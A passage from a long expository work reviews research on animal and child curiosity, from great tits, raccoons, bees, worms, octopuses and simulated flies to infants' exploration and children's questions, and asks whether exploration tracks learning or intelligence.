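Researchers have also bred separate lines of great tits that explore unfamiliar places quickly or slowly. If exploring made animals better learners, the fast line should learn faster. In one experiment, males from both lines learned that one colour marked food, then that the food had moved to another colour. The lines did not differ in learning the first task. On the second, fast-line birds took longer over each trial but needed fewer trials than slow-line birds, relative to their performance on the first task. Slow-line birds approached the apparatus sooner in both tasks.

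Other experiments with great tits also gave mixed results. *Personality affects learning performance in difficult tasks in a sex-dependent way* (2012) found that fast and slow explorers differed only at the hardest stage of a task, where fast explorers did better among males and slow explorers did better among females. Among 21 wild great tits in *Taking the Operant Paradigm into the Field*, a bird's exploration score did not predict how fast it learned to peck the right colour, but birds that had solved a separate problem learned faster.

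Speed may be the wrong measure of curiosity, because a bird that dashes around a new room may take in less about each part of it than a slower bird does. In *Personality and Information Gathering in Free-Ranging Great Tits*, van Overveld and Matthysen (2013) removed the food from outdoor feeders and recorded which birds came back to check. In summer, fast-exploring juveniles visited the empty feeders less often than slow-exploring ones. In winter, exploration speed made no difference. Checking an empty feeder lets a bird find out whether the food has returned, so at least in summer the fast explorers gathered less of this information, and they should not be counted as more curious merely because they explore quickly.

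### Do animals that explore more learn faster?

Results from single experiments are mixed. Starlings that were quickest to feed in a new place also tended to solve a task faster, according to *Not by transmission alone*. But goats that explored more did worse at telling shapes or patterns apart and at keeping track of hidden objects, according to *Factors Influencing Individual Variation in Farm Animal Cognition*.

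Dougherty and Guillette, in *Linking personality and cognition*, combined 66 results from 25 studies of 652 animals from 19 species. They counted a correlation as positive if faster or more accurate learners were also bolder, more active, more exploratory, more sociable or more aggressive. The average correlation was 0.098, which would explain about 1 per cent of the variation in learning, and its 95 per cent interval, from −0.074 to 0.281, includes zero.

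The average strength of the correlations, ignoring their direction, was 0.268. Because this average can't be negative, it mainly reflects how widely the results are spread. Chance differences between samples explain only about a third of that spread. Personality therefore probably affects learning in some animals and tasks, but in opposite directions in different cases.

One popular explanation for the mixed results is that fast explorers learn a new task quickly but adjust slowly when the rules change, while slow explorers do the reverse. Dougherty and Guillette found no support for either part of this explanation. Their most promising finding was a correlation of 0.363 between learning and boldness towards predators, but it is based on five results and its interval just includes zero. Boldness towards new objects or food, which is closer to curiosity, showed no reliable link with learning.

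### Why puzzle boxes give a different answer

Dougherty and Guillette left out puzzle boxes because it is unclear which mental abilities they test. The link with exploration is stronger in puzzle-box tasks. Amici, Widdig and colleagues combined studies of which individuals find new ways to get food, and found that animals that explored more or were more attracted to novelty innovated more. The summary of their work gives no average effect, and the effects differed between wild and captive animals.

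Both analyses can be right. An animal in a learning experiment is usually already used to the equipment and repeats a choice until it has mastered the task, whereas an animal with a puzzle box has to approach a strange object and find, by chance, an action that works. Curiosity would help with the puzzle box, but so would at least three other traits.

One is a varied set of movements. Suppose each different action an animal tries has a 10 per cent chance of opening the box. An animal that tries two actions has a 19 per cent chance of success, and one that tries eight has a 57 per cent chance, even if it has no interest in how the box works. The spotted hyenas that tried the widest range of actions were the most successful at opening a box like the one in the carnivore experiment. *Wild raccoons demonstrate flexibility and individuality in innovative problem-solving* reports the same in raccoons.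 Only 8 of 35 raccoons opened a box with a single solution, and the only useful predictor of success was the variety of actions a raccoon tried on its first visit. The successful raccoons tried fewer different actions as they gained experience, as we would expect if they explored to find the food and then stopped.

Persistence also helps animals solve problems. Meerkats do well on physical problems, but *In what sense are dogs special?* notes that the researchers who tested them suspected this was due more to persistence than to cognitive ability. Persistence can also look like curiosity, since either can keep an animal working on a problem for a long time.

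The third trait is low fear. In *Seizing opportunities*, Rössler, O'Hara and colleagues (2025) tried to separate low fear from the other traits in 11 captive Goffin's cockatoos. They first timed how long each bird took to fetch a piece of cashew from beside a strange object. Months later, they gave the birds a semicircle of 20 different puzzle boxes, after the birds had learned to feed calmly from the same boxes without the mechanisms. The less fearful birds solved no more puzzles than the others and were no keener to handle them. So fear may affect whether a bird gets started rather than how well it solves a problem, though 11 birds are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

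The cockatoos' success did go with a combined score for how much they engaged with the puzzles. The score included touching puzzles they had already solved, which brought no food and so might be a sign of curiosity. But it also included time spent near the puzzles and contact with ones that still held food, so a bird that badly wanted cashews could have scored highly too. When Rössler and colleagues left the birds alone with the strange objects for five minutes after the last piece of nut, the birds rarely showed any interest, though by then they had seen each object at least ten times.

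Age is another reason to distinguish exploration from innovation. Young orangutans explore more than adults, yet *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* reports that adults innovate more across primates, although chimpanzees show no clear difference. Amici and colleagues also found more innovation in older animals. Adults have more strength and experience, which may matter more for innovation than an interest in new things. Low-ranking primates also innovate more, perhaps because they get less food, but Amici and colleagues found no clear support for the idea that poor competitors innovate more.

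Differences between species are just as hard to interpret. *Big Cat Coalitions* describes an experiment in which lions explored a puzzle box more than leopards and tigers did, and also did better at it. The researchers credited the lions' social life. But group size had no effect on success among the 39 carnivore species.

### Animals that carry on after the food is gone

A better sign of curiosity is an animal that keeps working on a puzzle when no reward is left. In March 2026, UBC's *Raccoons solve puzzles for the fun of it, new study finds* reported an experiment by Hannah Griebling and Benson-Amram with captive raccoons in Colorado. The puzzle box had nine entrances, three easy, three medium and three hard, with latches, sliding doors and knobs. It held one marshmallow per 20-minute trial. The raccoons often ate the marshmallow and then opened other entrances, sometimes finding all three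 kinds of solution available in a trial. They tried many of the easy mechanisms and varied the order. When the mechanisms were hard, they relied more on one that worked but still opened others.

The raccoons spent about as long on the hard box as on the easy one, although the easy trials came first and the hard ones last. The researchers, quoted in PuzzCulture's *raccoons solving puzzles for the love of the game* (2026), point to this order in reply to the objection that the raccoons were looking for another marshmallow. If the raccoons had been learning that the box only ever held one, they should have spent less time on it as the trials went on.

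That reply shows that the raccoons' interest did not fade, but not why. If they never learned the rule, they may have kept hoping for food. Curiosity is the better explanation only if they knew the box was empty. *This adorable footage shows how some animals solve puzzles purely for fun* (Lloyd, 2026) describes the box as clear plastic, so they may well have known, though a raccoon that relies on touch and smell might not trust what it sees. Giving some raccoons a box that had never held food would help show whether they were curious or hoping for food.

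Griebling and Benson-Amram call the behaviour "information foraging". A raccoon that knows three ways into a bin can still eat if someone secures one latch, so selection could favour a liking for opening things. The best reward functions gave Singh and colleagues' simulated learners the same kind of liking. The raccoons may equally have enjoyed working the latches with their sensitive paws, which would be closer to play than to wanting to find something out.

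Lloyd also describes a 2013 experiment in which six chimpanzees at Whipsnade Zoo used sticks to push objects through a maze of pipes. The objects were sometimes Brazil nuts and sometimes dice, and the chimpanzees were keen to work even for the dice, which hunger can't easily explain. But they may have wanted the dice to play with, and with only six animals it is hard to say how typical they were.

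### Is there one intelligence to compare?

The claim that the most intelligent animals are curious assumes that animals can be ranked by a general ability, not just by a specific skill such as opening latches. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this overlap as a single factor, *g*. Researchers look for *g* in animals by giving the same individuals several tasks and checking whether their scores correlate. Holekamp and Miikkulainen (2017) argue in *The evolution of general intelligence in all animals and machines* that many animals have general intelligence, and that a good theory of how it evolved should also predict when machines could have it.

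The evidence varies by species and task. In *The relationship between learning speed and personality is age- and task-dependent*, Zidar, Balogh and colleagues (2018) gave several learning tasks to red junglefowl, the wild ancestors of chickens. Birds that learned one task quickly did not reliably learn another quickly, so their learning speed gave no evidence of a general ability.

Where scores on different tasks do correlate, the cause may not be reasoning. An animal that is calm around strange equipment, keeps trying and uses its paws in many ways will do well on most puzzle boxes. Differences between animals in these traits would produce a general factor even if all the animals reasoned equally well. If researchers then measured curiosity by how soon and how long an animal handled a new object, calmness and persistence would raise that score too. Intelligence and curiosity would appear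 to go together because both tests partly measured these traits.

The claim that curiosity increases with intelligence has little direct support. Problem solving tends to increase with brain size across several groups of animals, but the only experiment here that changed brain size produced fish that were calmer, wandered more and ate less unfamiliar food. The argument from animals could rest on a weaker claim, that every highly intelligent species has at least some curiosity. Apes, kea and ravens are consistent with that, but they would be weaker evidence if much simpler animals were just as curious.

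## Exploration in insects, octopuses and worms

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* explores, even though it is only about a millimetre long and has just 302 neurons. Exploring alone doesn't make it curious, because an animal might explore without any interest in new things, or like new things without finding information rewarding.

### A worm that has lost its food

When researchers move a worm from a patch of the bacteria it eats to a bare plate, it turns often and stays near where it started. After about 15 minutes, it turns much less and travels further. *Maximally informative foraging by Caenorhabditis elegans* (Calhoun, Chalasani and Sharpee, 2014) calls these two phases local and global search, and argues that the worm moves as it would if it were trying to learn as much as possible about where food is.

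The simulated searcher starts with a map of how likely each place is to contain food. Before each step, it calculates how much each possible move should reduce its uncertainty on average, whether or not it smells food there. Smelling nothing is also informative, because it makes food nearby less likely. If *q* is the chance of smelling nothing when food is nearby, each step without a smell multiplies the odds that the food is somewhere else by 1/*q*.

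Calhoun and colleagues set the initial probability that the food was elsewhere at about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If each step without a smell multiplies the odds that it is elsewhere by ten, those odds are still only 1 to 100 after 98 steps, but 100 to 1 after 102. The searcher therefore circles the area for a long time and then suddenly leaves in a straight line.

Calhoun and colleagues adjusted the model to match how far worms had moved by the end of local search. With the same settings, the model also predicted how long local search lasted. They compared it with a simpler explanation, that worms turn more when the smell of food drops and then get used to the change. If that were right, worms would turn less after leaving a thin patch of bacteria, because the smell would drop less. But the worms turned about as often after thin patches as after thick ones.

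But a worm could follow nearly the same paths without a map or any probabilities. In the model, the logarithm of the odds rises at a fairly steady rate, so a simple timer that ends local search when it reaches a threshold works almost as well. Calhoun and colleagues estimate that three neurons would be enough for such a timer.

Margolis and Gordus (2025), in *A stochastic explanation for observed local-to-global foraging states in Caenorhabditis elegans*, doubt that there is a switch at all. In recordings of 1,631 worms from an earlier experiment, only about half seemed to make a single abrupt change. Margolis and Gordus simulated the same number of worms that turned at random, at a rate that fell smoothly with time. After *t* minutes without food, the average rate was

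1.49*e*^(−0.11*t*) + 0.19 turns per minute.

This gives about 1.7 turns a minute at the start, 0.7 after ten minutes and 0.25 after half an hour. Random events tend to bunch together, as heads do when someone tosses a coin many times, so some simulated worms seemed to switch abruptly and others didn't. The real worms showed a similar mixture, though their apparent switches came slightly earlier. The simulated worms matched the real ones less well when Margolis and Gordus gave them just two turning rates and a sudden switch between them.

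Under this explanation, the worm needs only a fading trace of its last meal. Margolis and Gordus add that worms in the earlier experiment turned more at first if they had come from denser food, which conflicts with what Calhoun and colleagues found. The smooth decline seems the better explanation for now because it is simpler and accounts for the worms that never seemed to switch.

Even if worms did calculate probabilities, they would be seeking information about food in order to eat. None of these experiments tested whether worms like new things. *C. elegans foraging as a model for understanding the neuronal basis*, a review, reports that researchers have also seen protists, which are mostly single-celled and have no neurons, search near their last meal and then further away, as animals do.

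### Scouts and recruits

*The Case for Octopus Consciousness* describes how forager bees first make short and long flights in random directions, which let them learn about their surroundings, and only later fly directly to food. But *Do bumble bees play?* (Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that bumblebees rarely explore other areas once they have found nectar, as we would expect if they explored only to find food.

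Some honeybees explore much more than others. When a colony outgrows its hive, fewer than 5 per cent of the departing swarm search for a new home. The biologist Gene Robinson and colleagues found that these nest scouts were 3.4 times as likely as other bees to also become food scouts, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Insects have personalities too, research on honey bees indicates*. The researchers call this novelty seeking because the same bees scouted in two different situations.

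Robinson and colleagues also found thousands of differences in gene activity between the brains of scouts and other foragers. Some involved dopamine-related chemicals, glutamate and GABA, which help regulate novelty seeking in vertebrates. Some bees that had never scouted began to do so after treatment with glutamate or octopamine, and blocking dopamine signals reduced scouting, so these three chemicals probably help cause it.

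*Search Behavior of Individual Foragers Involves Neurotransmitter Systems Characteristic for Social Scouting* suggests that what looks like novelty seeking may consist of separate routines, such as a particular flight pattern and closer attention to sights and smells. A drug could therefore increase scouting by changing either routine, without making new things attractive. Scouts also look for food or a nest, both of which the colony needs.

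### Bees bred to ignore, or not to ignore

Another group of researchers bred honeybees for differences in latent inhibition. Animals that show this effect, as many do, are slow to learn that a smell means food if they have often met it without food. To measure it, the researchers exposed queens and drones to an odour 40 times without a reward, for four seconds each time, and then paired the odour with sugar six times. According to *Tyramine and its Amtyr1 receptor modulate attention in honey bees (Apis mellifera)*, bees that responded to the odour on at most one of the six trials founded a line with high latent inhibition, and bees that responded on five founded a line with low latent inhibition.

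The biologist Chelsea Cook and colleagues then made colonies from bees of each line. Cook (2020) calls the high line focused and the low line curious in *Some bees are born curious while others are more single-minded*. Each colony could visit two feeders with equally good food. One stayed the same for four days, and the other changed its smell, colour and place every day. The focused colony rarely visited the changing feeder, while the curious colony visited both equally.

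An equal split is weak evidence of curiosity, because a bee attracted to novelty should prefer the changing feeder. The bees in the low line may just be bad at ignoring things. Lemanski, Cook and colleagues (2019) report in *A Multiscale Review of Behavioral Variation in Collective Foraging Behavior* that scouts tend to have higher latent inhibition than the recruits that follow them to food. So the bees that Robinson's group calls novelty seekers tend to resemble the line that Cook calls focused. Lemanski and colleagues suggest that bees with high latent inhibition may be quicker to look for something new when a known source runs low. Until someone reconciles these results, it is hard to know which bees, if any, are curious.

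### How a colony can share out exploring

A single forager can't look for new flowers and collect from known ones at the same time, but a colony can do both. Scouts search for good food, then return and signal its direction and distance to other bees with the waggle dance. In the patch example, a lone forager lost 3 units of food by trying a safe new patch, then gained an average of 1 unit a day. If three nestmates could follow a scout to a good patch, and each gained as much as the scout did, the average gain would be 4 units a day, and the colony would recover the loss the next day. Exploration by a short-lived insect can therefore benefit the colony, even if the insect makes little use of the information itself.

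The best number of scouts depends on how food is distributed. Models reviewed by Lemanski and colleagues predict that colonies do best with few scouts and many recruits when food is concentrated in a few rich patches. When patches are small, evenly spread and easy to find, colonies do better with more scouts. Recruits are especially useful when patches differ greatly in quality, because the dances send them to the best ones. Experiments have supported the predictions about when recruits are most useful.

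Genetic variety helps produce this mixture. A honeybee queen mates with up to 20 drones, and the daughters of different drones can differ in how likely they are to scout. Colonies with more varied fathers are more likely to include the rare kinds of bee that scout, and so to discover new patches.

Mixing focused and curious bees doesn't always lead to more exploring. When Cook and colleagues made a colony with half of each, it mostly used the familiar feeder. The focused bees danced faster (0.59 turns per second, compared with 0.52 for the curious bees) and attracted more followers. Cook suspects that the curious bees would become more useful if the familiar food ran out, but the experiment didn't test this.

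Natural selection acts largely on the colony, so a colony can explore well even though most of its members explore little. A recruit can learn where food is without searching for it. This resembles how a young orangutan learns from its mother which fruit to open, though the recruit learns something much narrower.

### Bumblebees that roll balls

The bees described so far were looking for something useful, but Galpayage Dona and colleagues studied bumblebees rolling wooden balls, which had no obvious use. The researchers let 45 bees walk along a clear path from their nest to sugar water and pollen, with nine loose balls on one side of the path and nine balls stuck to the floor on the other. In sessions of three hours a day for 18 days, the bees left the path and rolled balls 910 times in total, and one bee did so 117 times. The balls never gave them food, and the researchers never saw a bee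 try to feed from one or mate with one.

Before rolling a ball for the first time, bees showed no clear preference between an area with loose balls and one with fixed balls. Afterwards, they entered the area with loose balls an average of 33 times and the other area 21 times, so they seem to have liked being able to move the balls.

In a third experiment, 42 bees reached their food for two days through a yellow chamber and a blue chamber in turn, only one of which contained balls. When the researchers then let each bee choose between the two chambers, both now empty, more bees chose the colour previously paired with balls than would be expected by chance (p = 0.026). This is good evidence that something about the balls was rewarding. But the other chamber had contained no objects, so the bees may have liked having objects around rather than rolling them.

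Novelty doesn't explain the rolling very well. Bees rolled more over the first few days and then less, whereas interest in a new object should fade from the start. Galpayage Dona and colleagues also gave balls to 13 young bees and 33 older ones that had never encountered them. The young bees rolled an average of 11 times and the older ones 4 times, so age matters even when the balls are equally new.

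Bees also did not get faster at rolling balls with practice, although they do get faster at handling flowers. If they enjoyed learning progress, they might be expected to improve, though speed may be the wrong measure. They may simply have liked the movement. Bees evidently can find something other than food rewarding, but nobody has shown that they find information rewarding.

### Twenty kinds of simulated fly

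It is even harder to tell what a fruit fly finds rewarding. To study this, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues trained simulated flies with different artificial motives and checked which ones behaved most like real flies (*Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, October 2026).

The real data came from an earlier experiment on nine flies. Researchers held each fly by the head in the dark and recorded its brain activity while it walked on a floating ball. Activity in one brain region weakly predicted whether the fly would turn left or right 8 to 15 seconds later.

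Each simulated fly had a realistic body and chose one of seven movements every tenth of a second: walking forward, turning left or right gently or sharply, stopping, or grooming. It trained among obstacles and smells for 50 million choices, with no food or other outside reward. Kutscher and colleagues compared 20 kinds of internal reward. Some were for prediction errors, uncertainty or learning progress, some for varied experiences, and others for control over what the fly sensed. After training, the simulated flies walked on a virtual ball without sight or smell.

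The best overall match came from a method called DIAYN, short for "Diversity is All You Need", which rewards a learner for developing distinct skills. At the start of each run, the program draws a skill at random, and this influences the fly's choices until the run ends. A separate network tries to identify the skill from what the fly senses. At each step the reward is

log *q* − log *π*,

where *q* is the probability that the network gives to the correct skill and *π* is the probability with which the fly chose the movement it made. If *q* is 0.8 and *π* is 0.25, the reward is about 1.16, using natural logarithms. If *q* is only 0.1, the reward is −0.92. The fly therefore learns skills that lead to recognisably different experiences, while keeping its movements varied within each skill. It gets no reward for finding anything out about the world.

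Kutscher and colleagues tested how well they could predict turns from internal activity, and how well they could predict them from the fly's current movement alone. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The table compares real flies with DIAYN and with Never Give Up, which the researchers class as a curiosity method.

| | Predicted from internal activity | Predicted from movement | Ratio |
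|---|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 66.5% | 60.5% | 1.10 |
| DIAYN | 82.1% | 74.7% | 1.10 |
| Never Give Up | 65.4% | 66.3% | 0.99 |

On the first measure alone, the curiosity method is much closer to the real flies. DIAYN is better on the ratio, which Kutscher and colleagues consider important because it shows whether internal activity carries information that movement doesn't. DIAYN also reproduced how much individual flies differed in their preference for left or right. Patterns in its network resembled how activity in the two halves of the fly's brain relates to walking and turning. Nine of the 20 methods clearly failed because they never turned on the ball or turned only one way.

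A comparison like this can rule out a particular method, with a particular body and training, as an explanation for the flies' behaviour, but it can't show that real flies have the reward that matched best, because different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. A reward for opening boxes did this in the work of Singh and colleagues. DIAYN's skills also stay fixed for a whole run, which makes lasting habits more likely. This can't fully explain the match, because an untrained version and another method that also kept its skills fixed showed much less variety. But a real fly could get a lasting preference for one side from its genes or its development, without any reward.

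Kutscher and colleagues suggest that evolution may have given individual flies different habits so that the population covers more ground. If so, DIAYN's reward might describe what selection favoured rather than what any fly wants. The flies were walking in the dark with no smells, so they had almost nothing to be curious about. The poor match between most curiosity methods and their behaviour therefore doesn't show that flies lack curiosity.

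### Octopuses with bottles, bricks and caps

Octopuses have the best reputation for curiosity of any invertebrate, but little research supports it. When Kuba, Gutnick and Burghardt wrote *Learning from play in octopus* (2014), they knew of only four papers on exploration and play in octopuses, covering two species.

In a study published in 1999, Jennifer Mather and Roland Anderson gave floating pill bottles to eight giant Pacific octopuses. An octopus would first bring the bottle to its mouth, perhaps to check whether it was food. It then squirted water at the bottle, and when a current brought the bottle back, squirted it away again. One of the eight kept this up for nearly half an hour, according to Discover magazine. Anderson thought it was playing, since octopuses squirt much harder at things that annoy them.

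*When do octopuses play?* (2006) reports a later experiment in which 14 common octopuses received two Lego objects and two kinds of food on seven consecutive days. Nine did something that resembled play, mostly between the third and sixth days, after they had explored the objects and become used to them. Hunger made no significant difference, which suggests that they weren't just looking for food, though with 14 animals the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

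*Exploration and habituation in intact free moving Octopus vulgaris* (Kuba, Byrne and colleagues, 2006) describes the same set-up, probably with the same 14 animals. The octopuses lost interest in the objects during a trial, as expected of perceptual curiosity, but only five showed a significant decline over repeated trials. In another experiment, 23 octopuses that could see but not touch a prey-like object lost interest both during and across trials.

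An object's size can affect whether an octopus approaches it. *Novel object recognition in Octopus maya* used test objects about as big as the animal's body, because larger ones provoked aversion and the octopuses could ignore smaller ones. As with birds and apes, a poor choice of object could make an octopus look incurious.

The most recent study, Jarmoluk and Pelled's *Evidence of play behavior in captive California two-spot octopuses, Octopus bimaculoides* (2025), is also very small. The researchers trained nine wild-caught octopuses to unscrew a tube containing shrimp. Only three learned to do it, and the others never had access to the loose cap. After eating, all three let the cap float away, caught it and released it again, more than five times in a row. The researchers saw such a sequence once in one octopus, twice in another and five times in the third, during stays that averaged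 about three months.

No octopus played with the tube, which had held the shrimp itself and floated in a similar way to the cap. This suggests that the cap wasn't attractive because of the shrimp, even though it had come from a food container. Jarmoluk and Pelled also noticed that the octopuses that played were active and approached people, while the more withdrawn ones didn't play. This is weak evidence that temperament affected play, because the octopuses that didn't play never had a cap.

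If octopuses are curious, it isn't obvious why. Even the giant Pacific octopus lives for only four or five years, according to Literary Hub's *“She’s Bouncing the Ball!” On the Uncanny Way Octopuses Play*. *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* points out that play usually occurs in animals with a sheltered youth, when it may prepare them for adult social life. Octopuses have no sheltered youth and live alone as adults.

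An octopus with a year to live could still benefit from exploring, because it could use a good hunting place hundreds of times. The danger of exploring is a bigger problem than the short lifespan, since an octopus has a soft body and no shell.

Living alone could also make octopuses either more or less curious. An octopus can't share a discovery as a bee does, so exploring has to benefit the octopus itself. But it also can't learn what to eat from its mother, as an orangutan does, and it hunts many kinds of prey, so exploring may be its only way to find out. That is a reasonable answer to Nagel's question about why an octopus would need a desire to know, but hunger and trial and error might be enough. Since we could easily explain either a curious or an incurious octopus, octopuses aren't a good test of the selection claim.

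### Exploring by rule

Worms search efficiently, and protists search without a nervous system, but neither is broadly intelligent. So exploration alone can't explain an ape's intelligence. The ape must also be able to remember what it finds and use it in new situations.

Exploring by a fixed rule isn't evidence of an epistemic drive. The worm's paths fit a model that maximises information, but a fading trace of its last meal could produce very similar paths. The same caution applies to cleverer animals whose behaviour fits such a model. There is still no test of whether an invertebrate will give up food for information it can't use. Bumblebees would be good candidates, since they can learn which of two coloured chambers leads to something they like.

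## Children's questions and exploratory play

An 11-month-old baby who bangs a toy on a table can't explain why, and neither can an octopus that squirts a bottle. But children soon learn to talk, and their questions show more precisely what they want to find out.

### Babies and impossible toys

In *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, Stahl and Feigenson (2015) showed 11-month-olds toys that either behaved normally or seemed to break the laws of physics. In one event, a toy rolled down a ramp and behind a screen, towards a wall that stuck up above the screen. When the experimenter lifted the screen, the toy was either in front of the wall or on the far side, as if it had gone through. In another event, the experimenter pushed a toy along a surface, and it either stayed on the surface or went past the edge without falling. Ten infants saw each of the four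 outcomes. They then had a minute to explore the toy they had watched and a new one.

Infants who had seen a toy in an impossible event preferred it to a new toy, while infants who had seen a possible event had no preference. How infants played with the toy also depended on the event. Infants who had seen the toy pass through a wall tended to bang it rather than drop it, compared with infants who had seen the wall stop it (p = 0.029). Infants who had seen the toy float in the air tended to drop it rather than bang it, compared with infants who had seen it stay on a surface (p = 0.056). They didn't treat the new toy in these ways.

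Stahl and Feigenson think the infants were testing hypotheses, since banging a toy can show whether it is solid and dropping it can show whether it falls. The finding needs replication, because each group had only ten infants and one of the two comparisons fell just short of significance. A simpler possibility is that the infants were trying to make the strange event happen again. *Telling Apart Motor Noise and Exploratory Behavior, in Early Development* suggests that, in similar cases, an unexpected change may just make infants' actions more varied, and that infants gradually favour the actions they learn most from. But more varied actions alone would not explain why these infants' actions matched what they had seen.

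In other experiments, Stahl and Feigenson taught infants that a toy made a particular sound. The infants learned this if the toy had just done something impossible, but not if it had behaved normally. They also failed to learn the sound of a different toy introduced just after an impossible event. General excitement should have helped them learn about that toy too, so it isn't a good explanation either.

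If infants explore because they want an explanation, giving them one should stop them. Perez and Feigenson (2022) tested this in *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations*. They first repeated the wall event with 46 infants, then gave them 30 seconds with the toy from the event and a new toy. Infants who had seen the toy apparently pass through the wall explored it for an average of 3.8 seconds longer than the new toy, while the others explored both about equally. Two more groups of 20 infants each also saw the toy apparently pass through the wall, but the experimenter then turned the wall round to show a large hole in it. Neither group preferred that toy to the new one. Among these 40 infants, those who looked at the hole for longer showed less interest in the toy that had gone through, relative to the new one.

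The infant experiment is better evidence of a search for an explanation than the experiment with dogs and the disappearing ball, which had no such control. The strange-looking wall might have distracted the infants, but they didn't look at it for significantly longer than other infants looked at a solid wall. Another possibility, which is harder to rule out, is that the hole simply made the toy ordinary again. An infant attracted to anything it can't predict would then lose interest, even if it had never looked for a cause. That attraction would still count as curiosity on Carruthers's account.

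The preference for the surprising toy has held up in a second experiment, but in the same laboratory. Perez and Feigenson measured how long infants explored, not whether they banged or dropped the toy, so they didn't test the most striking result again. They also tested the infants who saw the hole separately from those who didn't, and for the second group of 20 the difference was borderline (p = 0.05). In related work they cite, Sim and Xu showed 13-month-olds two boxes of balls in many colours. The infants spent longer reaching into a box if an apparently random handful from it had all been one colour. Caution is still reasonable, because famous results with infants don't always replicate in larger studies. *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers*, a study across many laboratories, failed to replicate an influential finding that infants prefer a character who helps another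 to one who hinders.

### Looking where there is something to learn

Younger infants can't do much with a toy, but researchers can track their eyes. In *Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity*, de Boer, Poli and colleagues (2025) analysed how 8-month-olds watched a shape that kept reappearing in one of four places on a screen. In each sequence, it appeared in one place 60, 80 or 100 per cent of the time.

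The researchers calculated how much an ideal learner would gain from each appearance. The information gain is the sum of *q* log₂(*q*/*p*) over the four places, where *p* is the probability of each place before the shape appears and *q* is its probability afterwards. At first each place has a probability of 25 per cent. If the shape appears at the top left, the learner might raise that place to 40 per cent and lower the others to 20 each, a gain of about 0.08 bits. If it then appears somewhere else, the learner gains about 0.07 bits. After 12 appearances, nine at the top left and one in each other place, another appearance away from the top left is more surprising than the earlier one was. But the learner gains only about 0.02 bits, because one more exception hardly changes its estimates.

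The infants looked longer when there was more information to gain and when sequences were less predictable. Once the researchers had controlled for both, surprise made no significant difference. This fits the idea that curiosity steers learners towards where they can learn most. However, an infant might look longer simply because it takes time to work out what has changed, not because learning is attractive.

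Giving infants a choice helps with this problem. In *Curious Choices*, Altmann et al. (2024) showed 68 infants aged 10 to 12 months two houses on a screen. When an infant looked at a house for 0.7 seconds, a new animal-like creature came out of it. Each house had its own species. The infants didn't switch between the houses at random, and they were especially likely to switch after seeing several similar creatures in a row. Their only reward was another picture. Still, they may have wanted variety more than to learn about the creatures.

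Infants don't seem to learn this selectiveness from adults who praise them for it. In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) found that 7- and 8-month-olds were most likely to look away from events that were very predictable or very unpredictable. In *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information*, Wu, Blanchard and colleagues (2022) report a similar preference in rhesus monkeys, which got no reward for looking. The simplest explanation is that humans and macaques inherited the preference from a common ancestor.

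### Toys that fail and toys that puzzle

By 16 months, infants can also use evidence to decide how to explore. In *16-month-olds rationally infer causes of failed actions*, Gweon and Schulz describe experiments with 83 infants and a toy that wouldn't work. An experimenter pressed a button on a green toy, which played music. The infant then received either the same toy or a yellow one, but in both cases the button did nothing. A red toy lay on a cloth within reach.

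If the toy had just worked for the experimenter, infants had some reason to think they were doing something wrong. Of these infants, 64 per cent handed the toy to a parent, and the rest went for the red toy. With the yellow toy, which had never worked for anyone, only 21 per cent turned to a parent.

In a second experiment, every infant got the green toy after watching adults try it four times. When one adult always succeeded and another always failed, 68 per cent of infants first turned to their parent for help. When the toy's failures had nothing to do with who pressed the button, only about 30 per cent did. The infants had apparently kept track of who had succeeded with the toy. But they presumably wanted the music, which would have given them a reason to explore even without any epistemic drive.

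Laura Schulz and Elizabeth Bonawitz had earlier studied exploration without a practical motive (*Serious fun*, 2007). They showed 64 children, with an average age of four years and nine months, a red box with two levers. When the experimenter and the child pressed both levers together, a duck and a straw puppet popped up in the middle. One group saw only this, so they couldn't tell which lever did what. Three other groups also saw each lever pressed alone, which showed them what each one did. The experimenter then brought out a new yellow box with one lever and left the child to play with both boxes for a minute.

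Children usually prefer a new toy. Of the three groups that knew how the red box worked, two spent longer with the new yellow box and one divided its time about equally. The children who didn't know how the red box worked spent longer with it. The groups had seen the duck and the puppet for similar lengths of time, so boredom with the red box can't easily explain the difference. But many of the children were visiting a science museum and may have been keener to explore than most.

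Of the 16 children who didn't know how the red box worked, 12 pressed each lever separately at some point, as a scientist would to find out what each one did. But they often pressed both together too, and a child who was just fiddling would probably press each one alone eventually. Later experiments from Schulz's laboratory varied how much there was to find out and whether children could test a toy's parts separately, and both affected how preschoolers played. When the children already had clear evidence, they played indiscriminately, which suggests that they isolate parts partly because there is something to learn.

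Some play is a less efficient way to get information. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) describes an experiment by Chu and Schulz in which four- and five-year-olds entered a room with pencils stuck to the wall, some within easy reach and others high enough to require a jump. Most children who were told to fetch a pencil took an easy one, but children who were invited to play often went for the harder ones. They probably didn't learn more about pencils by doing so, but they seem to have enjoyed the challenge. A child who works hard at something in play therefore isn't necessarily trying to find anything out.

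### What children ask, and where

Questions are less ambiguous than play. In *Children's Questions* (2007), the psychologist Michelle Chouinard analysed recordings of four American children, aged about one to five, talking with adults, mostly at home. The children asked an average of 107 questions per hour of conversation. About 76 of these were requests for information, and the rest were for other things, such as permission or attention. When the children didn't get the information they had asked for, they tended to keep asking.

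Two findings suggest that children who ask questions want explanations as well as attention. Perez and Feigenson cite studies in which children between two and five persisted more with "why" and "how" questions when the reply explained nothing. Preschoolers also prefer to learn from people whose explanations aren't circular. Children can also have practical reasons to ask. For example, a child who asks why the door won't open may want to go out.

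The four children Chouinard studied were not typical, and two were the children of language researchers. In *Children's Questions in Cross-Cultural Perspective* (2013), Gauvain, Munroe and Beebe used records from the late 1970s of 96 children aged three to five in small communities in Belize, Kenya, Nepal and American Samoa. These children asked for information about as often as Western children do, but rarely asked "why".

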